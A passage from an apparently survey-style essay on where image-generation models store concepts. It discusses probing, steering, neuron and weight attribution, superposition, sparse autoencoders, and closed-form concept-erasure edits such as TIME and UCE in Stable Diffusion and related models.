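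*FocusDiT* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shared MLP weights more directly, in a text-to-image model with about a billion parameters. In each block, a quarter of the hidden units had their own weights, and the other three quarters used the same weights in every block, with no translation in between. After 30,000 training steps, the FID was 30.58, compared with 31.29 for an ordinary model. When only a quarter of the units used shared weights, the FID was 32.33. The differences are small, and the versions with shared weights also had a component that the ordinary model lacked. Still, the result suggests that a text-to-image model can generate images about as well when its blocks share most of their MLP weights.

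Fang and colleagues describe the hidden units of an MLP as a visual vocabulary. They counted a unit as active for a patch when its output was positive, and found groups of units that were active mainly for particular content, such as animals. In PixArt-α, many units in the early and late layers were seldom active. The content-specific groups support the first half of the key-value account, that keys respond to recognisable patterns. They reveal little about what the values add, because a unit that responds to a patch of fur could add fur, lighting or something with no simple name. Fang and colleagues cite the language-model work for the claim that the values store visual knowledge.

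The extra component in their model is a small network that gives each patch a number, called a mask, and the model multiplies the MLP's output by it. In the earliest and latest blocks, the mask was close to zero for almost every patch. Fang and colleagues then deleted the eight MLPs with low average masks, which left 88% of the parameters, and found no significant loss of quality. Avrahami and colleagues had found that FLUX needed several of its first and last blocks, but they bypassed whole blocks, including attention. Those blocks may be essential because of their attention layers. Training with the mask may also have made this model rely less on its early and late MLPs than FLUX does.

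### Choices the prompt leaves open

A prompt leaves much of a picture's appearance unspecified. For example, "a photo of a person" doesn't specify age, hairstyle or sex, so these vary with the random noise. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* looks for the layers where the model's choice of these attributes becomes visible.

The researchers generated pictures from such open prompts and used a separate classifier to label what each showed. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations after each attention layer. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes for a person's sex were generally more accurate after self-attention than after cross-attention, and were most accurate near the middle of the U-Net. The paper's explanation is that self-attention brings random hints in separate patches, such as long hair in one and lipstick in another, into agreement.

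The researchers also tried to change the choices by steering, which adds a probe-derived vector to the activations, and by fine-tuning the weights of the selected layers. The table gives the distance between the model's mix of people and a reference mix, so lower is better.

| Attribute | Unchanged model | Steering after cross-attention | Steering after self-attention | Fine-tuning cross-attention | Fine-tuning self-attention |
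|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 | 0.535 | 0.463 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.681 | 0.770 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 | 0.449 | 0.524 |

Steering worked much better after self-attention for all three attributes. In fine-tuning, however, changing the cross-attention weights did more for age and race than changing the self-attention weights. The steering results fit the paper's description of self-attention as "the true locus of these decisions". But steering changes activations rather than weights, and the fine-tuning results give no reason to think that self-attention weights store what an older face looks like.

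The paper also argues that a model uses different mechanisms to generate an attribute depending on whether the prompt specifies it. Probes distinguished the two cases with 57% to 89% accuracy, depending on the attribute. However, the two cases used differently worded prompts, which would leave traces in the activations even if the model generated the faces in the same way.

The method also worked on larger models. For "a photo of the USA president", SDXL usually draws Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. Steering the 20 of its 70 self-attention layers with the best probes produced Obama in 83% of 100 pictures. Steering 20 random layers produced him in 51%, which suggests that the choice of president is spread fairly widely through SDXL. Steering all 70 produced him in 91% but changed the rest of the picture much more. In SANA, the researchers steered gender through 6 of the 20 blocks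 they counted.

### A circuit for spatial relations

Researchers can also study attention weights in small models trained for the purpose. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) made 10,000 pictures of two coloured shapes, with captions such as "red triangle is above blue circle". They used these pictures to train transformers similar to PixArt, with different text encoders. One encoder gave every token a fixed random vector plus a code for its position in the sentence, so it had no knowledge of language.

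With the random encoder, the largest model relied mainly on two cross-attention heads. The first, in layer 2, compares each patch's position with the relation word. For "above", the match is strongest at the top of the canvas and weakens towards the bottom. The head's value and output matrices then write a marker into the patches where the first shape should go. The second head, in layer 4, makes the marked patches attend to the word "triangle" and adds information about the shape to them.

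Switching off the first head's attention to relation words lowered spatial-relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. Switching off the second head's attention to shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Wang and colleagues also gave the second head artificial patches containing only a position and the first head's marker. The marker was enough to make those patches attend to "square".

In the first head, the value and output matrices pass on a location marker, which the query and key matrices of a later layer use. Value-output weights therefore don't always carry appearance. This makes the face transplants harder to interpret, because some of what Kang and colleagues moved with those weights may have been instructions for later attention layers.

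A model trained with T5 solved the same task differently. Hiding the relation word from it had little effect, because T5 had already mixed the relation into the vectors of other words. Hiding the second shape word lowered the accuracy of shapes and relations by about 50%. Wang and colleagues also moved the objects by editing that word's vector. When they subtracted the part that stood for "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right", the shapes changed places but kept their colours.

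The T5 model was also sensitive to small changes in wording. Adding "the" before the second object reduced the model's spatial accuracy from 81% to 50%, while the model with random vectors went from 84% to 86%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the T5 model's reliance on a single word's vector, which any extra word can disturb. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained with CLIP also took the relation mainly from the second shape word, and adding "the" didn't reduce its accuracy.

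The three models had the same denoiser design and the same pictures, so differences in which words and heads mattered came from the text encoder alone. A map of attention heads in FLUX may therefore describe its pairing with T5 as much as the transformer itself. In larger models, meaning may also move during generation. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) concludes that meaning doesn't simply stay with the tokens that first encoded it.

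### From faces and shapes to large text-to-image models

Wang and colleagues tried their method on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model that draws ordinary scenes. The model was poor at spatial relations, with meaningful accuracy for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects. For "A dog is on the left of a human", the spatial information was mostly in the relation word but partly in the nouns, so the model didn't exactly match either of the two small ones. They found three heads whose weights had the expected spatial pattern. Sparse spatial heads may therefore exist in large models too, but the clean two-step circuit probably arose partly because the small models' images had only three shapes and two colours.

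The face results are harder to extend to other subjects because all the datasets contain single, centred faces, which lets a model keep attending to the same places while the style changes. By Kang and colleagues' measure of spatial layout, ImageNet was about eight times as far from their 256-pixel face photographs as the stylised portraits were. They did not transplant weights between faces and ImageNet. A face model that then has to learn bicycles might also need new query-key matrices, which would hold part of what makes a bicycle look right, such as how its wheels line up.

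Their experiments also concern the look of a whole dataset. After fine-tuning on animal faces, every picture should show an animal. A text-to-image model, by contrast, has to keep thousands of styles apart and produce Van Gogh's only on request. Some of its weights must therefore connect the name to the style, and a face generator without prompts has no such weights. In FLUX, the same attention layers process text and image, so a value may come from the word "Gogh" or from an image patch. This makes even the division between query-key and value-output weights harder to apply.

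Interventions on text-to-image models can at least affect concepts through both groups of weights that mattered for faces. *ActErase* (2026) suppresses a concept in a latent diffusion model by replacing MLP activations with those from an unrelated prompt. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes two methods that prune weights in the MLP's second matrix, which holds the values, and another that switches off neurons in the value matrices of cross-attention. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) changed what the model drew for "cat" by slightly rotating cross-attention matrices.

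These findings fit the face experiments, but they would also fit a model in which both groups only pass on a signal that later layers need. To help distinguish the two possibilities, researchers could fine-tune a model such as PixArt-α on one unfamiliar style, named in the captions, and then copy the fine-tuned value-output matrices and MLPs into the original model, one group at a time. They would also have to transplant self-attention and cross-attention separately, because only cross-attention receives the name directly.

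## Single neurons, sparse features and the joint work of many components

MLPs and value-output matrices affect appearance, but even a small weight matrix in an image generator contains hundreds of thousands of numbers. Some researchers have therefore looked for concepts in much smaller parts, down to single neurons and single weights. Switching off less than a tenth of the neurons in a layer can remove a style or an object. But the same neurons usually affect several concepts, and changing different sets of weights can remove the same concept.

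### Switching off units in a GAN

The approach is older than diffusion models. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a random vector into a picture in one pass. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied GANs that had each learned one type of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. A layer in these networks produces several hundred small maps, each showing how active one unit is at every position in the picture.

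The researchers marked where a unit's activity passed a threshold to find units that matched an object. They compared this area with the area a separate segmentation network labelled as, for instance, a table. The score was the overlap of the two areas divided by the total area they covered. One unit in a dining-room model scored 0.34 for tables, which varied in colour, material and viewpoint. In that unit's layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables.

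A unit can match an object without helping to produce it, so Bau and colleagues also forced units on and off and measured the average causal effect:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\big]$$

Here U is a set of units, c is the object, and s_c is how much of the object the segmentation network finds. The units are set to a high value typical of the object in x_on and to zero in x_off. There are too many possible sets to try them all, so an optimisation procedure gave each unit a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers kept the 20 units with the highest scores.

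Switching off 20 of 512 units removed most of the people, curtains and windows from pictures of conference rooms. The same method removed trees from pictures of churches. Tables and chairs became smaller but rarely disappeared, and windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN had learned to treat some objects as optional and others as part of the scene.

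They also switched on 20 door units at single positions in church pictures. The doors that appeared matched the size, material and style of each building. The same units produced no door in the sky or on a tree. Later layers must therefore help determine whether a door appears and what it looks like, even though 20 units can trigger one.

### Neurons that respond to an artist's name

Basu and colleagues tried a similar experiment in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They worked in the two cross-attention layers that LocoGen had identified for style, where each key or value vector has 1,280 entries, or neurons. The selection took four steps:

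1. Collect prompts that name an artist, such as Van Gogh, and prompts with no particular style.
2. Multiply the encoded last subject token of each prompt by the key or value matrix.
3. For each neuron, compute a z-score, which compares the difference between the two groups of prompts with the spread of the values.
4. Rank the neurons by the absolute size of the z-score and drop the highest-ranked ones while the model generates a picture.

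Basu and colleagues dropped 30, 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons, about 2% to 8%. The style faded more as they dropped more neurons, but picture quality also fell. They attribute the loss of quality to the dropped neurons also carrying information about other visual attributes.

Dropping one of these neurons has the same effect as deleting a column of 768 weights from the matrix, so the experiment tests weights. But the selected neurons respond to the artist's name where the prompt enters the U-Net, so dropping them could stop the name from reaching the rest of the network without changing the weights that produce the brushstrokes. The comparison of CLIP scores also has no run with the same number of random neurons dropped, so some of the fall in scores may come from general damage to the network.

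### Weights whose removal makes a subject appear

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, used the word "neuron" for a single weight in the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They began with a few photographs of a particular subject, such as someone's cat, and a placeholder name for it. Their loss L is low when the model can remove noise from those photographs given the placeholder, while still drawing other cats normally. Shrinking a weight θ slightly lowers this loss if

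$$\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} > 0$$

The method adds up this quantity over several steps as the weights shrink, and selects every weight whose total exceeds a threshold.

Setting the selected weights to zero makes the cat appear when the prompt contains its placeholder, whereas switching off tree units in a GAN removes trees. One subject required zeroing 1.32% of the attention-layer weights on average, and four subjects required 7.01%. When Liu and colleagues zeroed the weights for a cat and a wooden pot together, the model could draw both in one picture.

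In one value matrix, the two sets shared only 2.42% of their combined members. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the subjects are well separated, but the overlap is small mainly because the sets are small. If each set contained the average 1.32% of the weights, two random sets would share only about 0.7%.

These weights are unlikely to store the cat, since it appears only once they are deleted. The choice of which weights to delete is the information added to the model. The list of deletions for one subject is about 1.43 megabytes, large enough to hold several compressed photographs, so it could contain much of the information about the cat.

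### Pruning the MLPs

*ConceptPrune* also selects single weights, but in the second matrix of each MLP, which holds the values in the key-value account. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, compared prompts such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" with "a cat". They scored the weight in row i and column j by

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\;\|H_j\|_2$$

where H_j lists the activity of hidden unit j over all the prompts and image positions. The method selects a weight if its score for the Van Gogh prompts is among the top k% in its row and is higher than its score for the plain prompts. Because |W_ij| is the same in both scores, the second condition depends only on whether hidden unit j is more active when the prompt names the style.

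The researchers repeated the selection at each of roughly the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and permanently zeroed every weight selected at any of those steps. This removed less than 3% of the weights in these matrices. They estimate this is about 0.12% of the whole model, which is still around a million weights.

Chavhan and colleagues tested the method on ten object classes in Stable Diffusion 1.5. After pruning, an image classifier recognised the erased object in 1.8% of pictures on average, and the other objects in 80.4%. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and got averages of 13.3% for the erased object and 66.0% for the others. The original paper doesn't specify one of the method's settings, so they had to choose it themselves. The separation between objects may therefore depend on how the method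 is tuned.

Some of the pruned weights served more than one concept. Erasing the English springer, a dog breed, also removed a few related breeds. In another experiment, Chavhan and colleagues compared prompts about men and women, then deleted the weights for one sex. Across 35 professions, this switched the sex of the person in the picture in 87% of cases, but sometimes the person disappeared.

### Three features in two neurons

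One explanation for such side effects is superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks. A layer with only two neurons is enough to show the geometry. Suppose that it has to represent cats, boats and snow, and assigns each one a direction, with 120 degrees between them:

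$$f_{\text{cat}} = (1,\,0), \qquad f_{\text{boat}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_{\text{snow}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only a boat is present, the activation is f_boat. The readout for boats is 1, and the readouts for cats and snow are −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. The two neurons can therefore represent any one of the three features at a time without error.

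Errors appear when features occur together. If an image contains a cat and a boat, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the readout for each falls to 0.5. If it also contains snow, the three vectors cancel out and the activation is zero. The arrangement works well only if the features are sparse, meaning few are present at once. Cats, boats and snow seldom appear in the same picture, so a network loses little accuracy by representing them with overlapping vectors.

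The table shows what happens to each feature's own readout when a researcher switches off a neuron.

| Feature present | Activation | Both neurons on | First neuron off | Second neuron off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Snow | (−0.5, −0.87) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Switching off the first neuron removes cats and weakens boats and snow, so a researcher who tested only cats might mistake it for a cat neuron. Switching off the second neuron leaves boats and snow with the same activation, (−0.5, 0), so later layers can no longer separate them. Each concept here corresponds to a direction, and each neuron supplies one coordinate of several directions.

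How well a network represents a feature may depend on how often the feature occurs. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) describes toy models trained on data with 1,000 features. In models with 100 dimensions, the more frequent features tended to have longer vectors. Most vectors had a length near 1 or near 0, so the models represented some features well and barely represented others.

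Superposition would explain why dropping 100 neurons both weakens Van Gogh's style and damages the rest of the picture. Another possible explanation is that the neurons serve general functions, such as contrast, that every style needs. Memorised images may not share neurons in this way, since researchers have tied some of these images to individual neurons, as discussed in a later section.

### Sparse autoencoders

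If concepts are directions, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector x as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The vector z has many more entries than x, one for each feature. The first term of the loss penalises errors in reconstructing x. The second adds up the entries of z and so favours explanations that use few features. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Many newer versions drop the second term and set all but the k largest entries of z to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder with three features could recover the directions for cats, boats and snow.

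In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov and colleagues (2024) trained such networks on the updates that certain transformer blocks add to the image's activations in SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate a picture in a single step. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) reports that Surkov and colleagues found highly interpretable features, which they labelled by having vision-language models summarise what a few dozen strongly activating pictures had in common.

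Labels of this kind can be wrong. In the GAN experiments, people who saw the 20 pictures that most activated one unit labelled it "sofa", but across 1,000 pictures the unit responded mostly to ceilings. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which studies the image-recognition network DINOv3, describes a related problem. If researchers keep every picture above an activation threshold, many of the examples only just pass it, and a small change in the threshold can make a feature seem to mean something else.

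### Layout before the first step is complete

Tinaz and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 steps to see how features develop during denoising, which a one-step model can't show. They collected activations for 200,000 prompts from three transformer blocks near the middle of the U-Net, at the start, halfway point and end of denoising. They trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of block and time.

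To label the features, they ran object detection and segmentation on finished pictures and checked which objects overlapped with the positions where each feature had been active. They then predicted where an object named in the prompt would appear in a new picture by comparing the word for it with the labels of the strongest features at each position.

For the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background", activations from the first denoising step were enough to outline the objects, although the model's estimate of the finished picture still showed nothing recognisable. More generally, Tinaz and colleagues report that they could predict the composition "surprisingly well" before the first step was complete.

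They also tested whether the features influence the picture. To confine apples to one quarter of the image, they changed the block's update Δ at position (i, j):

$$\tilde{\Delta}_{ij} = \begin{cases} \Delta_{ij} + \beta \sum_{c} f_c & \text{inside the target area} \\ \Delta_{ij} - \sum_{c} f_c & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

Here the f_c are the directions of the features for apples and β is the strength of the intervention, which they scaled to the activations at each position. To change the style, they added a style feature's direction at every position. Tinaz and colleagues found that the effect depended on the stage of denoising:

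- Early interventions could change the composition.
- By the middle stage, the composition was settled, but interventions could still change the style.
- In the final stage, only minor details of texture changed.

This ordering agrees with *ConceptPrune*, where weights selected in roughly the first ten steps were usually enough to remove a concept. It also resembles the results for Infinity, where the prompt had its strongest effect at the coarsest scales.

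The interventions are better evidence than the predictions, but they don't remove a feature exactly. The formula subtracts the same vector everywhere outside the target area, even though a feature's strength varies by position. Where the feature was inactive, the subtraction pushes the activation in the direction opposite to the feature's. The autoencoder also can't reconstruct the activations perfectly, so some of what the U-Net uses may be missing from the list of features.

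### From a sparse feature to the weights

A sparse feature describes activations. A feature for palm trees shows that the model's activations have a consistent direction when it draws palm trees, but doesn't identify the weights that produced that direction. The autoencoder's weights don't identify them either, because the autoencoder is a separate network that isn't part of the image model's checkpoint.

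The features in these two studies are especially hard to trace because the autoencoder receives the combined update from each transformer block's self-attention, cross-attention and MLP. As with causal tracing, the information may also have come from earlier blocks or denoising steps.

Tying a feature to weights would take at least two more steps. Researchers would first have to find which parts of the network write the feature. For an MLP, they could take the dot product of the feature's direction with each hidden unit's value vector, then multiply by the unit's activity to get how much that unit adds to the feature for a given picture. They would then have to change the weights of the main contributors and generate pictures without the autoencoder. If palm trees disappeared and other plants did not, those weights would at least be necessary for palm trees. To show that the weights contain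 what a palm tree looks like, researchers would also have to rule out that the weights merely pass on the name.

### Weights that promote a concept and weights that suppress it

Nguyen and colleagues estimate the effect of every weight on a concept directly, without using features. Let J(c, w) measure how strongly a model with weights w produces concept c. They assume that the effect on J of removing several weights is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

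One could estimate the contributions by removing random groups of weights many times and fitting a linear model to the results. Earlier work of this kind needed 100,000 trials to explain a single prediction of an image classifier, and an image generator is far slower to run. Nguyen and colleagues instead use a first-order approximation:

$$J(c, w) - J(c, w \text{ with } w_i = 0) \;\approx\; w_i\,\frac{\partial J(c, w)}{\partial w_i}$$

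The right-hand side multiplies the weight by the slope of J. Computing it for all the weights takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. A positive score means removing the weight should lower J, so the weight promotes the concept, while a weight with a negative score suppresses it.

The researchers tested the approximation by removing small random sets of weights 1,000 times. The predicted changes in J correlated well with the actual ones. The approximation may be less accurate for the weights with the highest scores, because they are not a random set.

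To find weights that promote a concept, Nguyen and colleagues defined J as the difference between the noise estimates for two prompts:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\big\|^2$$

The symbol ∅ stands for an empty prompt, whose estimate they hold fixed. J therefore measures how much the concept's name changes the estimate. A weight that only passes on the name can score high just as easily as one that stores part of the concept's appearance.

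They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same ten object classes, removing 0.1% of the components for each class. They also compared different parts of the U-Net. The figures are the average rates at which a classifier recognised the objects.

| Where the weights were removed | Erased object | Other nine objects |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| MLPs | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
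| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

Removing MLP weights erased the object most completely and did the least damage to other objects. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that weights outside the MLPs are more entangled. This result supports the view that MLPs contain fairly specific content, but zeroing weights is a crude test of cross-attention. In the same benchmark, UCE, which rewrites cross-attention matrices instead of zeroing their entries, reduced recognition of the erased object to about 3% and left recognition of the others at 79%.

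To find weights that suppress an object, the researchers used five real photographs of it and defined J as the negative of the ordinary training loss. Removing the weights with the most negative scores made the model better at drawing the object. The recognition rate for generated cassette players, which Stable Diffusion 1.4 usually draws badly, rose almost fourfold.

| Object | Original model | Suppressing weights removed |
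|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7.2% | 27.6% |
| Chain saw | 69.0% | 98.2% |
| Church | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| Gas pump | 79.0% | 94.6% |
| Tench (a fish) | 80.4% | 93.4% |

Recognition of the other classes fell by 0.4 to 4.0 percentage points. The effect also held for nudity. On a standard set of prompts, a detector found 798 instances of nudity in the original model's pictures, 43 after the weights that promote it were removed, and 991 after the weights that suppress it were removed.

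The rule for suppressing weights is almost the same as the one in *Cones*. If J is the negative of the loss L, w ∂J/∂w is negative exactly when w ∂L/∂w is positive. The "concept neurons" for someone's cat are therefore weights that suppress the cat, which explains why zeroing them makes the cat appear. The main difference is that *Cones* introduces a new subject, while Nguyen and colleagues strengthen one that the model can already draw.

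### Several ways to remove one object

Nguyen and colleagues also erased objects by doubling the suppressing weights instead of removing any weights. The classifier then recognised the erased object in 3.5% of pictures and the other objects in 70.6%. Removing the promoting weights in the same comparison gave 1.6% and 70.4%. The two experiments changed weights chosen for opposite effects, yet led to nearly the same result. Whether an object appears depends on the balance between promoting and suppressing weights, so neither experiment alone shows that the object was stored in the weights that changed.

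The balance is nonlinear. Multiplying the suppressing weights by 1.5 had almost no effect, while tripling them reduced recognition of the other objects to 35.8%. Under a linear model, J would change half as much when the weights are multiplied by 1.5 as when they are doubled. Recognition rates need not change in proportion to J, but the sudden change suggests that the scores are reliable only for small interventions.

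The best place to intervene may also vary with the picture. In *DreamReader*, Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) trained small changes to SDXL Turbo's cross-attention activations to add spectacles. For a picture of Simba, the lion, the changes worked in the half of the U-Net that shrinks the image, but for one of Jack Sparrow they worked best in the half that enlarges it. These are only two examples, but a single ranking of the network's parts for "spectacles" would hide this difference.

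Nguyen and colleagues interpret their results as supporting the hypothesis that knowledge is localised in a small number of weights, and that removing these weights erases a concept without affecting others. The claim that other concepts are unaffected holds only approximately, since recognition of the other objects fell by seven percentage points. Removing Rembrandt's style could also affect the similar style of Caravaggio.

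After researchers removed the weights that promote parachutes, a classifier recognised a parachute in only 2% of pictures made from ordinary prompts. But an attack that optimises the prompt to bring the object back succeeded in 56% of attempts. The remaining weights must therefore still contain much of what the model needs to draw a parachute.

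## Editing weights as a test of where a concept is stored

Setting weights to zero is a crude test of what they do. Researchers can also rewrite a weight matrix so that it responds to "Van Gogh" as it used to respond to "a painting", while changing its other responses as little as possible. Such an edit takes less than a minute, and researchers have used it to remove styles and objects from Stable Diffusion and to update outdated facts. If this kind of edit removes a style, it may have deleted what the matrix stored or only redirected the artist's name.

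### The formula behind the edits

A weight matrix W′ turns an input vector k into an output W′k. Suppose that a researcher wants several inputs k_i to produce new outputs v_i. Papers on editing call these keys and values, but they are not the keys and values of attention. The new matrix W should minimise

$$\sum_i \|W k_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda \|W - W'\|^2$$

The first term penalises outputs that miss their targets. The second adds up the squared changes to the entries of the matrix, and λ sets how much those changes count. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

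$$2\sum_i (W k_i - v_i)\,k_i^\top + 2\lambda (W - W') = 0$$

Moving the terms with W to the left gives

$$W\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big) = \lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. For any positive λ, the matrix in brackets has an inverse, so

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

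This is a closed-form edit. It requires no training and no pictures, only the vectors for the old and new phrases.

### Why an edit damages similar concepts

A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show the side effects. Let W′ = I, k = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and λ = 0.1. The formula gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 & 0 \\ 0.91 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

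| Input | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited: (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| At right angles to it: (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Related to it: (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.06, 1.35) |

The edited input lands close to its target, and the input at right angles doesn't move. The related input loses nearly all of its first coordinate, although the researcher never asked for that. For a single edit, the formula simplifies to

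$$Wx = W'x + \frac{k \cdot x}{\lambda + k \cdot k}\,(v - W'k)$$

The output for any input x therefore shifts in the same direction, by an amount proportional to the dot product of x with the edited input. If the vectors for Monet and Van Gogh have a nonzero dot product, an edit to Van Gogh also changes Monet. A larger λ reduces every shift by the same factor. With λ = 1, the related input would move only to (0.35, 1.06), but the edited input would move only halfway to its target, to (0.5, 0.5).

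### Which matrices the methods edit

Four methods apply this formula or a close variant in different places. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced TIME, and *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) extended it to many edits at once with UCE. Basu and colleagues developed DiffQuickFix after their tracing experiments, and later developed LocoEdit for the layers that LocoGen finds.

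| Method | Matrices edited | Protection for other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DiffQuickFix | output matrix of the text encoder's first self-attention layer | λ term |
| TIME | key and value matrices of all cross-attention layers | λ term, usually 0.1 |
| UCE | key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers | list of concepts to preserve |
| LocoEdit | key and value matrices of the located cross-attention layers | λ term, 0.01 |

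Convenience influenced which weights these studies edited. Orgad and colleagues chose the cross-attention matrices that process text in Stable Diffusion because, for a given prompt, these matrices receive the same vectors at every denoising step and for every picture. Basu and colleagues note that the U-Net layers they had found by causal tracing contain non-linear functions, which rule out a closed-form update of a whole layer. The edits therefore never tested many of the convolutions and MLPs that could store a style's appearance.

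The formula fits newer designs less well. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE and LocoEdit as baselines, because they work without retraining on any architecture with linear cross-attention matrices. In FLUX, however, each block updates the text vectors based on the picture, so most blocks lack the fixed k that the formula needs.

### Editing the text encoder

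In DiffQuickFix, k is the vector at the last token of the name, after the first self-attention layer has gathered information from the earlier tokens. The target is the vector the old output matrix produced for a replacement phrase. Basu and colleagues judged from CLIP scores, averaged over styles, objects and facts, that the edit worked at layer 0 but failed at layers 1 to 11.

At layer 0, the method could remove ten styles and objects at once about as well as it removed one, and in a larger test it removed 50 artistic styles. In the examples shown, removing Van Gogh's style didn't harm Monet's. The method could also update who the US president is. For pictures of the president, the CLIP score for Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, while the score for Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

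The layer where editing works is also the only one that causal tracing identified. Its early position could explain both results, because a change at "Gogh" in a later layer may not reach the end-of-text tokens.

### Editing every cross-attention layer

Orgad and colleagues designed TIME to change what a model assumes when the prompt doesn't specify something, such as the colour of roses. TIME edits the weights so that the vector for each word in "a pack of roses" produces an output close to the one the same word produced in "a pack of blue roses" before the edit. The text encoder has already mixed "blue" into the vector for "roses", so the edit can ignore the word "blue" itself. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit takes about 0.4 seconds.

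The test covered 104 edits, each with five related prompts that should change and five neighbouring prompts that should not. Changing "a dog" to "a green dog", for example, should produce green puppies but leave cats unchanged. CLIP classified each picture as matching the old description or the new one. For the edited prompts, the share of pictures with the new attribute rose from 10.5% to 88.1%. For related prompts, it rose from 12.3% to 69.0%. The edits also affected neighbouring prompts, for which the share of pictures that kept the old attribute fell from 90.1% to 68.3%.

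Because the formula has no information about which animals count as dogs, it changes each prompt according to how much the prompt's vectors overlap with those of "a dog". This causes both the benefit for puppies and the damage to cats. Overall quality measures can miss this damage. On captions of everyday scenes, the FID improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10.

UCE addresses the problem by naming the concepts that should stay the same. If E is the set of inputs to edit and P the set to preserve, the solution is

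$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i k_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} W' k_j k_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} k_i k_i^\top + \sum_{j \in P} k_j k_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

In the small example, preserving the related input gives a matrix that swaps the two coordinates. The edited input reaches (0, 1) exactly and the related one stays at (0.71, 0.71), but the input (0, 1), which the simpler edit had left alone, now moves to (1, 0). In two dimensions, fixing the outputs for two inputs leaves no freedom to choose the output for a third. Stable Diffusion's text vectors have 768 dimensions, so a matrix can fix the outputs for many more inputs at once, though still a limited number.

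To test the limit of erasure, Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists, preserved the rest, and then generated pictures from everyday captions. The last column gives LPIPS, which measures how much each picture differs from the one the original model makes with the same prompt and noise.

| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID | Difference from the original pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
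| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

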